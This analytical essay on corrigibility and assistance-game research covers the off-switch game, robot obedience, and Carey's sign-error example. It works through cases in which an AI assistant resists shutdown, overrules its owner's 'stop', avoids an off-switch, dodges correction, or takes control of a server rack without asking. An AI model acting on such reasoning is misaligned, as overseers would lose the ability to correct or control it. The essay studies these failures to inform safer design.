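Both sides therefore expect an AI with good hypotheses to resist shutdown harmlessly, and one with bad enough hypotheses to resist it disastrously. They disagree about how likely the disastrous case is, and whether uncertainty was ever supposed to protect us from it. People who expect designers to get the prior wrong were counting on the off-switch as a backup, and the argument shows that uncertainty about values can't guarantee that the switch will work.

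*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduces a 2022 exchange in which Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this. Russell objected that the AI in the example is certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in three colours. He also applied the off-switch game to the sixth policy, "do nothing and keep observing". He treated it as an action like any other, which the AI can announce and let people refuse. He saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, and argued that if it isn't, the AI has a reason to let people decide.

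Russell's second point can be strong even when the AI thinks harm is unlikely. Suppose staying on to observe is worth 40 more than shutting down, except for a 1% chance that the AI is blocking a railway line, in which case staying on is 1,000 worse than shutting down. Staying on without asking is then worth 29.6. If the AI announces its plan and people always refuse in the harmful case, it can expect 39.6, less whatever it loses through mistaken refusals. It should therefore let people decide unless they would refuse a harmless plan about a quarter of the time or more. But if the AI doesn't consider that it might be blocking the line, it expects to gain nothing by announcing the plan, and to lose something if people might refuse. Russell's guarantee of harmlessness has to hold in fact, but the AI decides whether to ask based on its own estimate of harm.

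They also disagreed about small errors. Russell imagined an AI whose utility function is only slightly wrong, so that people still get 99.9% of what the right one would have given them, and pointed out that this is probably far better than they could do unaided. If the AI's function never differs from the true one by more than $\delta$ on any outcome it can reach, it loses at most $2\delta$ by the true standard, because it can overrate its chosen outcome by at most $\delta$ and underrate the best one by at most $\delta$. There is no such guarantee if the two functions agree on 999 outcomes in 1,000 and differ enormously on the last, because an AI that searches for the highest score may choose that last outcome.

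Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain of anything. He expects that under any learning rule anyone now knows how to state, the average utility function at that point will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything of value. He grants that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, so Russell's approach makes progress towards an AI that needs no correction. Neither offered evidence about how far the average would be from human values under a rule that designers might really use, and the dispute can't be settled without that evidence.

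### Before the evidence runs out

The argument is most convincing for an AI that has collected all the evidence worth having, or can confidently expect to. It leaves more room for value uncertainty before that point. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* outlines an approach in which a system observes what users say and do, infers their preferences, and helps them while asking clarifying questions. Engineers can already build and test such systems, which could be useful for a while even if their assumptions about people would fail in the limit. Cognitive science might also improve quickly enough to give designers, at each stage, a model of people good enough for the machines of the time.

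An AI that is still learning may be too weak to make the sixth policy worthwhile. Suppose the owner's assistant would pick the right project 95% of the time if it stayed on. If it resists shutdown and fails, the struggle does some damage, and the owner scores 50 instead of 60. Resisting is then better than shutting down only if it has more than a 22% chance of success. Below that, the assistant accepts shutdown, and its makers can use the time to correct its learning rule. But it cooperates only because it is weak, and its makers would see no warning in its behaviour as its chance of success approached 22%.

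The AI might also learn what it must not do before it learns everything people want. An AI that is realistically unsure what people want could be wrong about many things, but it could learn fairly easily that they don't want to be murdered. The important question is whether its hypotheses agree about what it must not do while still disagreeing about what it has yet to learn. Whether this is possible depends partly on whether those hypotheses include preferences about the AI's conduct.

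Shutdown may also be less of a loss than the original example suggests, because the owner would probably have the assistant repaired and restart it rather than carry on alone. The repaired version might score 98 on the project she wants, in which case the assistant would prefer shutdown to the 95 it expects from resisting. This works only if the assistant expects the repaired version to do well under its current hypotheses. If the owner wants to repair it because she needs a flood map, which was never among those hypotheses, a successful repair scores zero for both enzymes and the film, and the assistant has more reason to resist than it had before.

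## Robots that overrule human objections

The owner of the server rack could come back early, see the assistant taking it without asking, and tell it to stop. The assistant then has to work out why. She may object to losing the rack, or she may have misjudged the situation. If the assistant thinks she has made a mistake, it could have a reason to carry on.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses when a robot should follow a human's order and when it should instead do what the human seems to want.

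### What blind obedience costs

In the model, the human gives an order at every step, and the robot then chooses what to do. As in other assistance games, the human and the robot share a reward, and only the human knows the parameters $\theta$ that determine it. Every action has a list of numerical features, and its reward is the sum of those features weighted by $\theta$. The robot learns about $\theta$ from the human's orders, though she sometimes orders an action that isn't the best. Most of the results concern a simple version in which the robot's actions don't affect the next situation, so it never has to give up reward now to get more later.

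The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows the current order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects to get by acting as it does instead of obeying:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{human's order})\big].$$

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can improve on the human's decisions only if it sometimes disobeys.

By the first theorem, the best robot takes the action with the highest expected reward given its posterior. On average, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, because obeying is always one of its options. By the third theorem, it always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. An order from such a human rules out every $\theta$ under which another action would be better, so the robot has no reason to disobey.

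According to the second theorem, if the robot's estimate of $\theta$ converges to the truth after many orders, its advantage approaches the most that anyone could gain by correcting the human's mistakes. Its obedience approaches the probability that her order is the best available action. By then, it follows her orders only when it would have done the same anyway. A less rational human gives the robot more mistakes to correct, but her orders are weaker evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

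These results favour disobedience as long as the robot has an accurate model of the human. Milli and co-authors thought a real robot's model would almost certainly be wrong in some way, and spent much of the paper examining what happens when it is.

### Orders that no hypothesis supports

An order is dominated if it is not the best action under any value of $\theta$ that the robot considers possible. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that estimates $\theta$ and acts on its estimate never follows a dominated order. Suppose $\theta$ gives the weights on two features, and three actions have feature values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the weights add up to more than zero, and the first is best if they add up to less. No choice of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot will disobey an order to take it.

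The proof lets $\theta$ take any value, so an average of several hypotheses is also a hypothesis. If a robot considers only a short list of hypotheses, an order that compromises between them can be best on average without being best under any one of them. But if another action is better than the ordered one under every hypothesis on the list, it is also better on average, and the robot will disobey.

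The owner's assistant is in that position when she tells it to leave the rack alone. Taking the rack is better under all three of its hypotheses about the project, so evidence that only changes how likely it thinks each one is could not make it obey.

The fourth theorem is about the first order that a robot receives from a noisily rational human, who picks better actions more often, but not always. A robot can estimate $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes her order most probable, however implausible that value seemed beforehand. (The robot must limit the size of its estimate, because otherwise it could keep making the order more probable by scaling $\theta$ up.) A robot that uses this method obeys any undominated first order, so it is at least as obedient at that stage as any other robot of this kind. A robot that also considers its starting probabilities may disobey,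 because it may have started out thinking that every hypothesis supporting the order was very unlikely.

### How much difference one "stop" can make

Suppose a robot is about to take control of some valuable resource, and its owner can say "go ahead" or "stop". She chooses each reply with a probability proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$, where $U$ is how good the result would be for her and $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. As $\beta$ approaches zero she stops making mistakes, and as it grows her replies become random. We can set $\beta$ to 2, the value in Milli and co-authors' simulations, and say that refraining is worth 0. If taking power is worth $U$ to her, then

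$$P(\text{stop}\mid U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{U/2}}.$$

The table compares a robot that has two hypotheses about $U$ with one that has a third.

| Value of taking power | Chance she says "stop" | Two hypotheses: before | After "stop" | Three hypotheses: before | After "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 50% | 12% | 49.5% | 9% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 50% | 88% | 49.5% | 64% |
| −20 | almost 100% | – | – | 1% | 27% |
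| Expected value of taking power | | 8 | 6.5 | 7.7 | −0.7 |

After the order, the robot with two hypotheses raises its probability for the lower value from 50% to about 88%, because the owner is more likely to refuse a benefit of 6 by mistake than a benefit of 10. But taking power is still worth 6.5 on average, so the robot goes ahead. If she repeats the order, the expected value gets closer to 6 but never falls below it, so the robot won't stop however often she objects.

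The robot with three hypotheses stops because her order raises its probability that taking power would be harmful from 1% to about 27%, which lowers the expected value of going ahead to about −0.7.

Yet even this robot has almost no reason to ask her beforehand. Among 1,000 owners whose values match its starting probabilities, about ten would say "stop" because taking power would harm them, and obeying them would avoid a total loss of 200. Another 27 or so would say "stop" by mistake, and obeying them would forgo benefits of about 174. Asking all 1,000 therefore gains only 26, or 0.026 per owner. If asking would lose more value per owner than that, the robot takes power without asking. It would still stop if she objected, but she can do that only if she finds out what it is doing in time.

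The outcome also depends on the robot's starting probabilities. If the harmful hypothesis starts at 0.8% instead of 1%, her order raises it to about 23%, which leaves the expected value of taking power slightly positive, so the robot overrules her. It does so whenever the starting probability is below about 0.87%. A maximum-likelihood robot would stop even if it had started with a probability of one in a million for the harmful hypothesis, because an order to stop is most probable if taking power is harmful.

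The robot's response also depends on how often it thinks the owner makes mistakes, so two robots with the same beliefs about her values can respond differently to the same order. If we return the probability of the harmful hypothesis to 1% and set $\beta$ to 1, her "stop" raises it to 89%, and asking first is worth 0.19. If $\beta$ is 4, her "stop" raises it only to 7%, and the robot carries on.

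The fifth theorem generalises this. An error in $\beta$ can change the actions of a robot that makes the best use of its posterior, but not those of a maximum-likelihood robot, because changing $\beta$ only rescales its estimate of $\theta$. Milli and co-authors saw this as a reason to consider robots that are less than optimal in theory but depend less on an accurate model of human error.

### Her mistakes and the robot's

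Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already considered error-prone humans in their paper on the off-switch game, where a robot can act, switch itself off or wait for a human's decision. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no other passengers. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler couldn't judge whether it was driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to give her an off-switch. They found that a robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain how good its action is and when the human is more reliable. A robot that is certain should wait only for a perfectly rational human, since anybody else might choose wrongly.

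Their calculations used a bell-shaped belief about the action's value and the same kind of noisy human as in the "stop" example. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any belief and for different error rates when the action is good and when it is bad. Let $G$ again be the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good, and $L$ the expected harm from those where it is bad. Let $m$ be the chance that the human refuses a good action and $k$ the chance that she refuses a bad one. The robot does better by acting than by letting her decide if

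$$m\,G > k\,L.$$

Suppose that for the car $G$ is 10 and $L$ is 0.5. If the toddler presses the button at random, $m$ and $k$ are both 50%, and the car should drive on because $mG$ is 5 and $kL$ is only 0.25. An adult who would wrongly stop the car 1% of the time and rightly stop it 90% of the time should have the button, because $mG$ is then 0.1 and $kL$ is 0.45. If $L$ is zero, any chance of a mistaken refusal favours acting, as it did when Rob saw no possible loss in booking the hotel.

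*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot learns what the human wants. The human sends the robot a set of comparisons, for instance between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot infers a utility function from them and decides whether to try a new option, keep the existing one or let the human choose. If she makes mistakes and the robot is certain of her utility function, letting her choose is never its best option. If sending messages reduces utility, a robot with that certainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational human.

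They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and three ways of calculating that uncertainty led to fairly similar decisions. Benavoli and co-authors conclude that AI systems shouldn't rely on models that give no measure of uncertainty.

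That seems right, but they prove only that uncertainty is necessary for deferring to a fallible person. As in the original off-switch game, the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, so it always sees some chance of harm. The robot that thinks taking power is worth either 10 or 6 is also uncertain, but it has no reason to defer because both values are positive.

### Preferences missing from the model

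In 2017, Milli and co-authors ran small simulations in which a robot chose among ten actions, each with ten features. They drew the features and the human's weights on them at random from a normal distribution. A robot that estimated the weights by maximum likelihood earned more reward than one that always obeyed. It obeyed less and less as it learned, until it obeyed only when the human's order was the best action.

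They then gave the robot the wrong list of features. When the list included extra features that the human didn't care about, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. When the list left out some of the features she cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. The researchers concluded that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

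This could happen with the server rack. Suppose the assistant's model of what the owner cares about includes how fast each project gets done, but not who controls the company's hardware. The assistant can then interpret an order to leave the rack alone only as a mistake. If the model also includes control of the hardware, the assistant could take the same order as evidence that she cares about that control. If she turns out not to care, the main drawback of including it is some unnecessary caution at first.

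Milli and co-authors also proposed a way for the robot to detect an incomplete model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks how often it would have followed each order had that order been the first it received. The fourth theorem implies that a maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should follow nearly all of them if dominated orders are rare. If the robot would have disobeyed too often, it infers that its model is missing features and keeps obeying permanently. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary version when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

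This check works only if the missing preference shows up during the trial. An assistant could follow ten orders about file formats and simulation runs without learning that its model omits control over hardware. The owner's first order about the rack might come months later, when the assistant already relies on its model.

### A sign error and an off-switch

The program in those simulations lacked some features but otherwise worked as intended. In a paper published the same year, Carey asked what would happen if the programmers had written the reward function incorrectly.

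In Carey's basic scenario, $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or $-50$. The human knows $\theta$ and recommends an action. In 90% of cases the robot has the right formula and learns from her recommendation. In the other 10%, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54.

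The faulty robot is still uncertain about $\theta$ and has the right probabilities for it. But the risky action is better under both of its hypotheses, so the human's recommendation can't change what the robot does. The action causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected result by 2.5. The human can't make up for this in the other cases, because none is worth more than 2.

Carey then adds an off-switch that the human can use after the robot starts the risky action but before any harm occurs. The table shows the outcomes for several versions of the switch.

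| Version of the off-switch | What the faulty robot does if told to shut down | Best expected result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Carries on | Negative |
| The program forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Forced, but the robot can avoid the switch | Avoids the switch | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the working robot | 0 |
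| As above, with compensation for shutting down; avoiding the switch has a small cost | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| As above, with compensation; avoiding the switch brings a small gain | Avoids the switch | Negative |

The result of 0.9 comes from having the human recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. She gets 1 from the working robot and 0 from the faulty one. But forcing the robot to obey works only if it can't get around the shutdown switch beforehand. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down instead of doing anything useful.

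The compensation in the last two rows gives the robot as much for shutting down as it expected to get by continuing. This makes it indifferent once it reaches the switch, but then even a tiny gain from avoiding the switch, such as finding another use for its parts, is enough to change the robot's behaviour. Carey considers adjusting the compensation continually to keep the robot exactly indifferent, but then its preferences no longer determine what it does. If it deferred to the human whenever it was indifferent, it would defer at every point where she could shut it down, and so lose the autonomy that made it useful.

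Carey also finds a flaw in the trial period that Milli and co-authors suggested. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the human chooses the good action, the robot thinks it has predicted her choice correctly, so it passes the trial. It then acts on its own and always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot could keep ignoring her orders to shut down indefinitely while its records show perfect agreement with her.

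The sign error is a drastic fault, but Carey's main point doesn't depend on it. An off-switch is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't rely on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being correct. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the framework of assistance games, but the paper doesn't do so.

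### More than one round

The original off-switch game ends after a single decision. The blog post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL is the older name for assistance games) considers what happens if the game continues, if the human makes mistakes and if getting her answers has a downside.

The repeated version has 100 rounds and two possible activities. The first loses 1 each round and the second gains 1. The robot proposes the first, and the human, who can only approve it or order a shutdown, orders a shutdown. Suppose the robot thinks the second activity is equally likely to gain or lose 1 each round. If it ignores the order and proposes that activity next, it has an even chance of gaining 99 over the remaining rounds. It therefore expects 49.5 from ignoring the order and 0 from shutting down, so it stays on.

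The problem arises partly because the human could reject a single proposal only by ordering a shutdown. The post therefore gives her a third reply, which tells the robot to hold off without shutting down. If she still orders a shutdown, a robot that trusts her judgement can infer that none of its options is worth pursuing. But a robot that is sure the second activity is good would treat the order as a mistake, just as the robot with two hypotheses did.

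People are also more likely to make mistakes when they judge long, complicated plans. A robot could ask about one small step at a time, but 100 steps would require 100 answers, and its owner would soon get tired of answering. A commenter adds that small steps aren't always easier to judge. For example, someone asked to approve individual bits sent over the internet wouldn't know what they were approving.

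The post presents the way these robots fail as somewhat reassuring, because the robot that refuses to shut down in the repeated game at least abandons the activity that the human rejected. This suggests that robots could avoid the worst outcomes without being fully obedient. That may be true when a robot has learned that its proposal was bad. It is less reassuring when the proposal is to take power, because a robot that sees only benefits in doing so would continue after its owner rejected it.

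The commenter who raised the problem with small steps also distinguishes human error from a mistaken model of human error. If the robot knows exactly how a person tends to go wrong, it can still learn what she wants from her mistakes. The danger comes when it misinterprets her objections. One of the post's contributors imagines an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream and, when you ask for chocolate, decides that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes.

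### Facts that only one of them knows

Even a perfectly rational human can lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* with an assistant helping a user delete files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of these versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely.

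| Her system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for the human's decision, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. Older code does little harm on the wrong system, while newer code can crash it, so the assistant bypasses her only when a mistake would be minor.

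In this example, the human and the assistant want the same thing and the human makes no errors. The assistant overrules her, meaning it doesn't let her decide, because she can't see what kind of code it has. If it could tell her, it could always let her decide and the average would be 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if she knows everything relevant that it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows.

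Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example there are three operating systems: 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human can see only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait, which is worth 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, a better plan becomes possible, worth 4/3 on average, but it requires the assistant to run one kind of code without asking. Similarly, letting the assistant send her a few more messages can make it defer less, although letting it tell her everything would allow it to defer every time.

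Garber and co-authors don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They also point out that the scores may not capture everything the human cares about. For example, the table doesn't include whether she minds the assistant running code without permission. If she does, the plan worth 7/4 may be worse for her than the plan worth 1.

These results suggest that an agent deciding whether to take power should separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. If the owner says "stop" because she doesn't know that the rack is idle, the assistant can tell her and let her decide again. It needs to overrule her only if there is no time to explain or she wouldn't understand. An assistant that overrules her without trying to explain must think either that the delay would do too much harm or that she would still refuse.

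### When overruling is right

Overruling people benefits them on average if the robot is right about what they want and how often they make mistakes, as the car is about the toddler. But a robot that has left out an important hypothesis can be just as confident, so its designers have to account for that possibility themselves.

We can estimate how much this should worry the designers in the "stop" example. The robot with two hypotheses sees only a loss in obeying a mistaken "stop". It calculates that always obeying lowers the average payoff by about 0.18, because the owner occasionally refuses something that would have benefited her. If its designers think the chance that it has overlooked a harm of 20 is above about 0.87%, they should want it to obey. At 5%, obedience is worth about 0.83 more than letting the robot decide. Few designers could honestly claim to be more than 99% sure that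 a robot's hypotheses include every serious objection people might have to its taking power.

Milli and colleagues reach a similar view through a different argument. They want robots that can eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that err on the side of obedience until the models are good enough.

The car is also a favourable case because, although it ignores the toddler, her parents or the manufacturer can still stop it if something is wrong. A robot that overrules an order not to take power may leave nobody able to correct it afterwards, even if it was wrong about that order.

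## Which sets of value hypotheses make asking worthwhile

Suppose designers want an agent to ask before it takes power, and want it to ask because asking scores best by its own calculations. Uncertainty alone won't achieve this. The agent's hypotheses and its situation have to meet five conditions:

1. Some hypothesis ranks leaving the power alone above every available way of taking it.
2. The probability of that hypothesis, multiplied by the loss from taking power if it is right, exceeds the cost of asking.
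3. People would answer differently depending on which hypothesis is right.
4. Their answer arrives before the agent does anything it can't undo.
5. No cheaper source offers the same information.

These conditions apply to an agent that would otherwise take power. An agent that would otherwise not take power asks only if it might gain enough from getting permission.

### A gain of 1 and a loss of 20

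Suppose taking power gains 1 if people don't mind and loses 20 if they do, while leaving it alone scores 0. The agent thinks that people mind with probability $p$. If it can't ask, it should take power when $p$ is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. As in the off-switch game, a perfect answer is worth the smaller of the two expected regrets:

$$\min(20p,\; 1-p).$$

This peaks at about 0.95, when $p = 1/21$. The table assumes that asking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 and that the agent follows the answer.

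| Probability that people mind | Take power now | Ask first | Leave it alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.979 | 0.899 | 0 | Take power |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 | Ask |
| 4.8% | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | Ask |
| 50% | −9.5 | 0.4 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | −18.95 | −0.05 | 0 | Leave it alone |

The agent asks when $p$ is between 0.5% and 90%. Below that range it takes power without asking, and above that range it leaves power alone, also without asking. Agreement among its value hypotheses in either direction removes the reason to ask, so an agent that never asks about power may be very dangerous or very safe.

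Asking restrains the agent only when $p$ is between 0.5% and 4.8%, a small part of this range. Above 4.8%, an agent that couldn't ask would leave the power alone anyway, so asking can only lead it to take the power, if people approve.

For a gain of $G$, a loss of $L$ and a penalty of $c$ for asking, the agent asks when $p$ is between $c/L$ and $1-c/G$. If the loss were 2,000 instead of 20, the lower limit would fall to one in 20,000. If the penalty were 0.5, the range would shrink to between 2.5% and 50%, and if it were more than about 0.95, the agent would never ask. A fast agent loses more work than a slow one while waiting an hour for a reply, so faster agents may ask less often even if their values are the same.

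A different decision rule could make the agent ask about much less likely objections. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes minimax-regret querying, a proposal by Zhang and colleagues for an agent that is allowed to change some features of its surroundings and has to decide which others to ask its supervisor about. A minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example, the largest regret is 20 for taking power, 1 for leaving it alone and 0.1 for asking. An agent with this rule would ask even if $p$ were one in a million. It would also bother people with every far-fetched objection on its list, but it still wouldn't ask about an objection that wasn't on the list.

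### Getting a useful answer in time

REVOIR, the assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, shows how an agent might check whether a question will help. In the tests on ambiguous questions, a language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user wants and drafts up to five clarifying questions. For each clarifying question, REVOIR simulates the user's reply under each hypothesis, revises its beliefs and estimates how good its next answer would be. If the replies are the same under every hypothesis, the agent can't use them to learn which hypothesis is right.

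The wording of a question can affect how much an agent learns from the answer. The owner of the server rack might say yes to "May I use more computing power to finish sooner?" whether or not she minds losing control of her hardware. Her answer to "May I take over the rack until Friday, so that you can't use it?" is more likely to depend on whether she minds. An agent that wants information should therefore prefer the second question, but if its program counts any "yes" as permission, it should prefer the first.

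With a small language model, REVOIR asked between about two and six questions per conversation on tasks where its answer was final. On tasks where users could correct the answer, questions and corrections together totaled between two and four, and the answers were slightly better. Asking less is sensible if the user can still correct the answer with little effort.

REVOIR's shortcut sets the chance of a correction at one minus the probability of the most probable hypothesis, whatever action the agent is about to take, even though taking power can make a correction impossible. This does little harm in a question-answering test. But suppose an agent wrongly expects people to make it give the power back, so it counts the loss as 2 instead of 20. If $p$ is 4%, it takes power without asking, for a real expected value of 0.16, whereas asking would have yielded 0.86.

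The agent may also learn what people want without asking them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* mentions a method from 2019 that assumes people have already arranged their surroundings to suit their preferences. An assistant could take a lock on the server-room door as a sign that the owner doesn't want anyone using the servers without permission. If the lock leaves no doubt about that, asking the owner would waste her time.

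The assistant may learn as much from checking the door as from asking the owner, but asking also gives her a chance to object to its plan. If it finds the door unlocked and infers that she wouldn't mind, she will learn about the plan only after it has the rack.

### Preferences about results and about conduct

The assistant's three projects are results the owner might want. Hypotheses about results can disagree completely and still give an agent no reason to ask about power. The LessWrong post *resource gathering and precorriged agents* describes an agent that is equally likely to learn it should make paperclips or destroy them. It will learn which from something it can't affect, such as an observation of a distant galaxy. Until then, it expects no benefit on average from making or destroying paperclips.

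Suppose the agent could change the number of paperclips by 10 with its current tools, or by 1,000 with a factory. The factory will be worth 990 more to it whichever hypothesis turns out to be right, so it wants the factory now. The post extends this argument to an agent with many possible utility functions, each exactly as likely as its opposite.

Hypotheses can also be about how the agent gets its results. If a hypothesis gives a finished film a lower score when the assistant took the rack without permission, leaving the rack alone may be best even though it would help with every project.

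Preferences about conduct can give the assistant a reason to ask even when it already knows the answer. Suppose the owner would certainly lend the rack but would mind not being asked, which lowers the value of taking it without asking by 3, to −2. Asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant asks, although it learns nothing from her answer. The claim that a question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the agent does therefore needs an exception for people who care about being consulted.

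In *IRL and VOI*, on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contrasts two ways of making a machine welcome correction. A robot delivering a parcel thinks there is a 60% chance that the customer wants it at home and a 40% chance that she wants it at her office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. One route to her home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch, and if she sees the robot going the wrong way, she will correct it.

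A badly designed robot picks the most likely reward function and maximises it. It would take a detour to avoid the woman it is delivering for, because its current reward function assigns 1 to a delivery to her home and 0 to a delivery to the office, and she might redirect it to the office. Christiano's first fix is to have the robot treat what she wants as an unknown fact. Passing the restaurant, where she can correct it, then raises its chance of delivering to the right place from 60% to 100%. His other fix is to have the robot learn her preferences about how it does the task. If asked whether the robot should dodge her to avoid correction, she would obviously say no.

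If the robot treats her wishes as an unknown fact, it has no reason to pass the restaurant once it is sure of the address, but if it has learned that she doesn't want it to avoid her, it won't avoid her even then. Christiano finds the first approach more principled but thinks the second is much easier to adapt to machines with limited memory and computing power. He writes that he became much more optimistic about controlling AI after he began taking the second more seriously.

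### Christiano's argument from obvious preferences

Christiano's (2017) blog post, also called *Corrigibility*, applies this idea to honesty and control. He argues that an agent doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. They also want help acquiring resources and staying in effective control of them.

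Christiano's "act-based" agent considers what its overseer wants in the short term, including how she wants the agent to behave. It could do this by predicting how she would answer "How happy would you be if I did this?" He thinks that if the agent is considering an action precisely because it would manipulate her or stop her from correcting the agent, the agent should easily predict that she would object.

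Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that such predictions seem easy only to humans. Christiano replied that any kind of mind would find it easier to judge whether a plan misleads somebody than to invent a plan that does. An agent capable of deceiving us should therefore also be able to tell that we would mind. He also expects developers to get plenty of evidence about this early on. If near-future systems can predict our objections well enough, more intelligent ones should be able to as well.

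If Christiano is right, a realistic agent would be well over 90% confident that people would mind losing control. Its hypotheses would count against taking power, whereas the assistant's all favor it. The agent would therefore leave the power alone without asking, even if it remained very unsure what else people wanted.

Even an agent with only a rough idea of people's preferences could know that people would want it to have a better one, so it would help them correct its mistakes. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, because many slightly wrong starting points lead towards acceptable behaviour.

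The argument is most convincing for blatant acts, such as locking people out of their own computers, and less so when the agent gains control gradually. An assistant might borrow an idle server, then take over the scheduling, then the backups, without ever considering a step that the owner would obviously reject. To see the problem, it would have to predict how the owner would feel about all the steps together.

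Christiano also sets aside whether the agent's predictions will stay reliable in situations unlike its training. He thinks the most plausible solution is adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a system fail and train it on them. He grants that learned corrigibility isn't adequate protection against such failures. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), which revisits his proposal, warns that the proposal sounds much simpler than it is.

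### How an agent could miss an obvious preference

An agent can't learn that people object to losing control if none of its hypotheses includes that objection. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study an agent whose observations are independent draws from one source. They prove that if the true hypothesis starts with a positive probability, its probability approaches 1 as the data accumulate. If the true hypothesis is missing, the probability goes to whichever hypotheses come closest to predicting the data.

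Suppose the owner hates losing control of her hardware and complains 60% of the time when a colleague borrows a server without asking. The assistant considers only two explanations for her complaints. Either she is sometimes in a bad mood and would complain 5% of the time, or she dislikes delays to her work and would complain 20% of the time. After ten borrowings and six complaints, the evidence favours the second explanation by about 2,000 to 1. The assistant is now almost certain, wrongly, that she complains because of delays, and it will take the rack if it can do so without delaying her.

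The evidence may also never favour the right hypothesis, even if it is on the list. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Rohin Shah described an attempt to train a neural network to infer both what people want and how they plan from simulated human behaviour. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether this was impossible, since someone who pursues one set of preferences perfectly can behave exactly like someone who pursues another set as badly as possible. The theorem by Bengio and colleagues doesn't help here, because it assumes that different hypotheses predict different data. If the owner locks the server room, she may value control, or she may overestimate the risk of burglary. Unless the two explanations predict different behaviour, the assistant can only go by its starting probabilities.

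The assistant could predict her objection correctly and still override it. Suppose the loss of 20 comes entirely from her fear that an assistant in control of the rack would ruin her work. She puts the chance of this at 40% and the damage at 50. If the assistant puts the chance at 1%, it calculates a loss of only 0.5. That is less than the gain of 1, so it takes the rack. It treats her wish for control as a means to good results, and thinks that taking control itself is a better means.

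Christiano partly invites this reply when he writes, in the piece about the delivery robot, that the customer has no fundamental interest in the process the robot uses, and that what the robot learns about the process serves as "robust instructions". This is plausible for parcels, but many people do have a fundamental interest in who runs their company or their country. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano warns against an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. He thinks that even a slight difference in values would make such an agent the overseer's adversary, and that this could also happen in an assistance game. His argument therefore depends on the agent respecting people's wishes about its conduct without first checking whether those wishes serve their other goals.

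### Whether a small doubt survives learning

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that the owner would object. The other numbers are the same as before, so it would ask if it needed the rack today. But it won't need the rack until next month, and until then a colleague borrows a server every day without asking. The owner complains 10% of the time if she minds losing control, and 2% of the time, for other reasons, if she doesn't.

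Every quiet day multiplies the odds that she minds by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. After 28 quiet days, the probability that she minds has fallen below 0.5%, and the assistant will take the rack without asking. Its conclusion is correct if she doesn't mind, and she is spared a question. But if she does mind, there is still about a 5% chance that she says nothing for 28 days.

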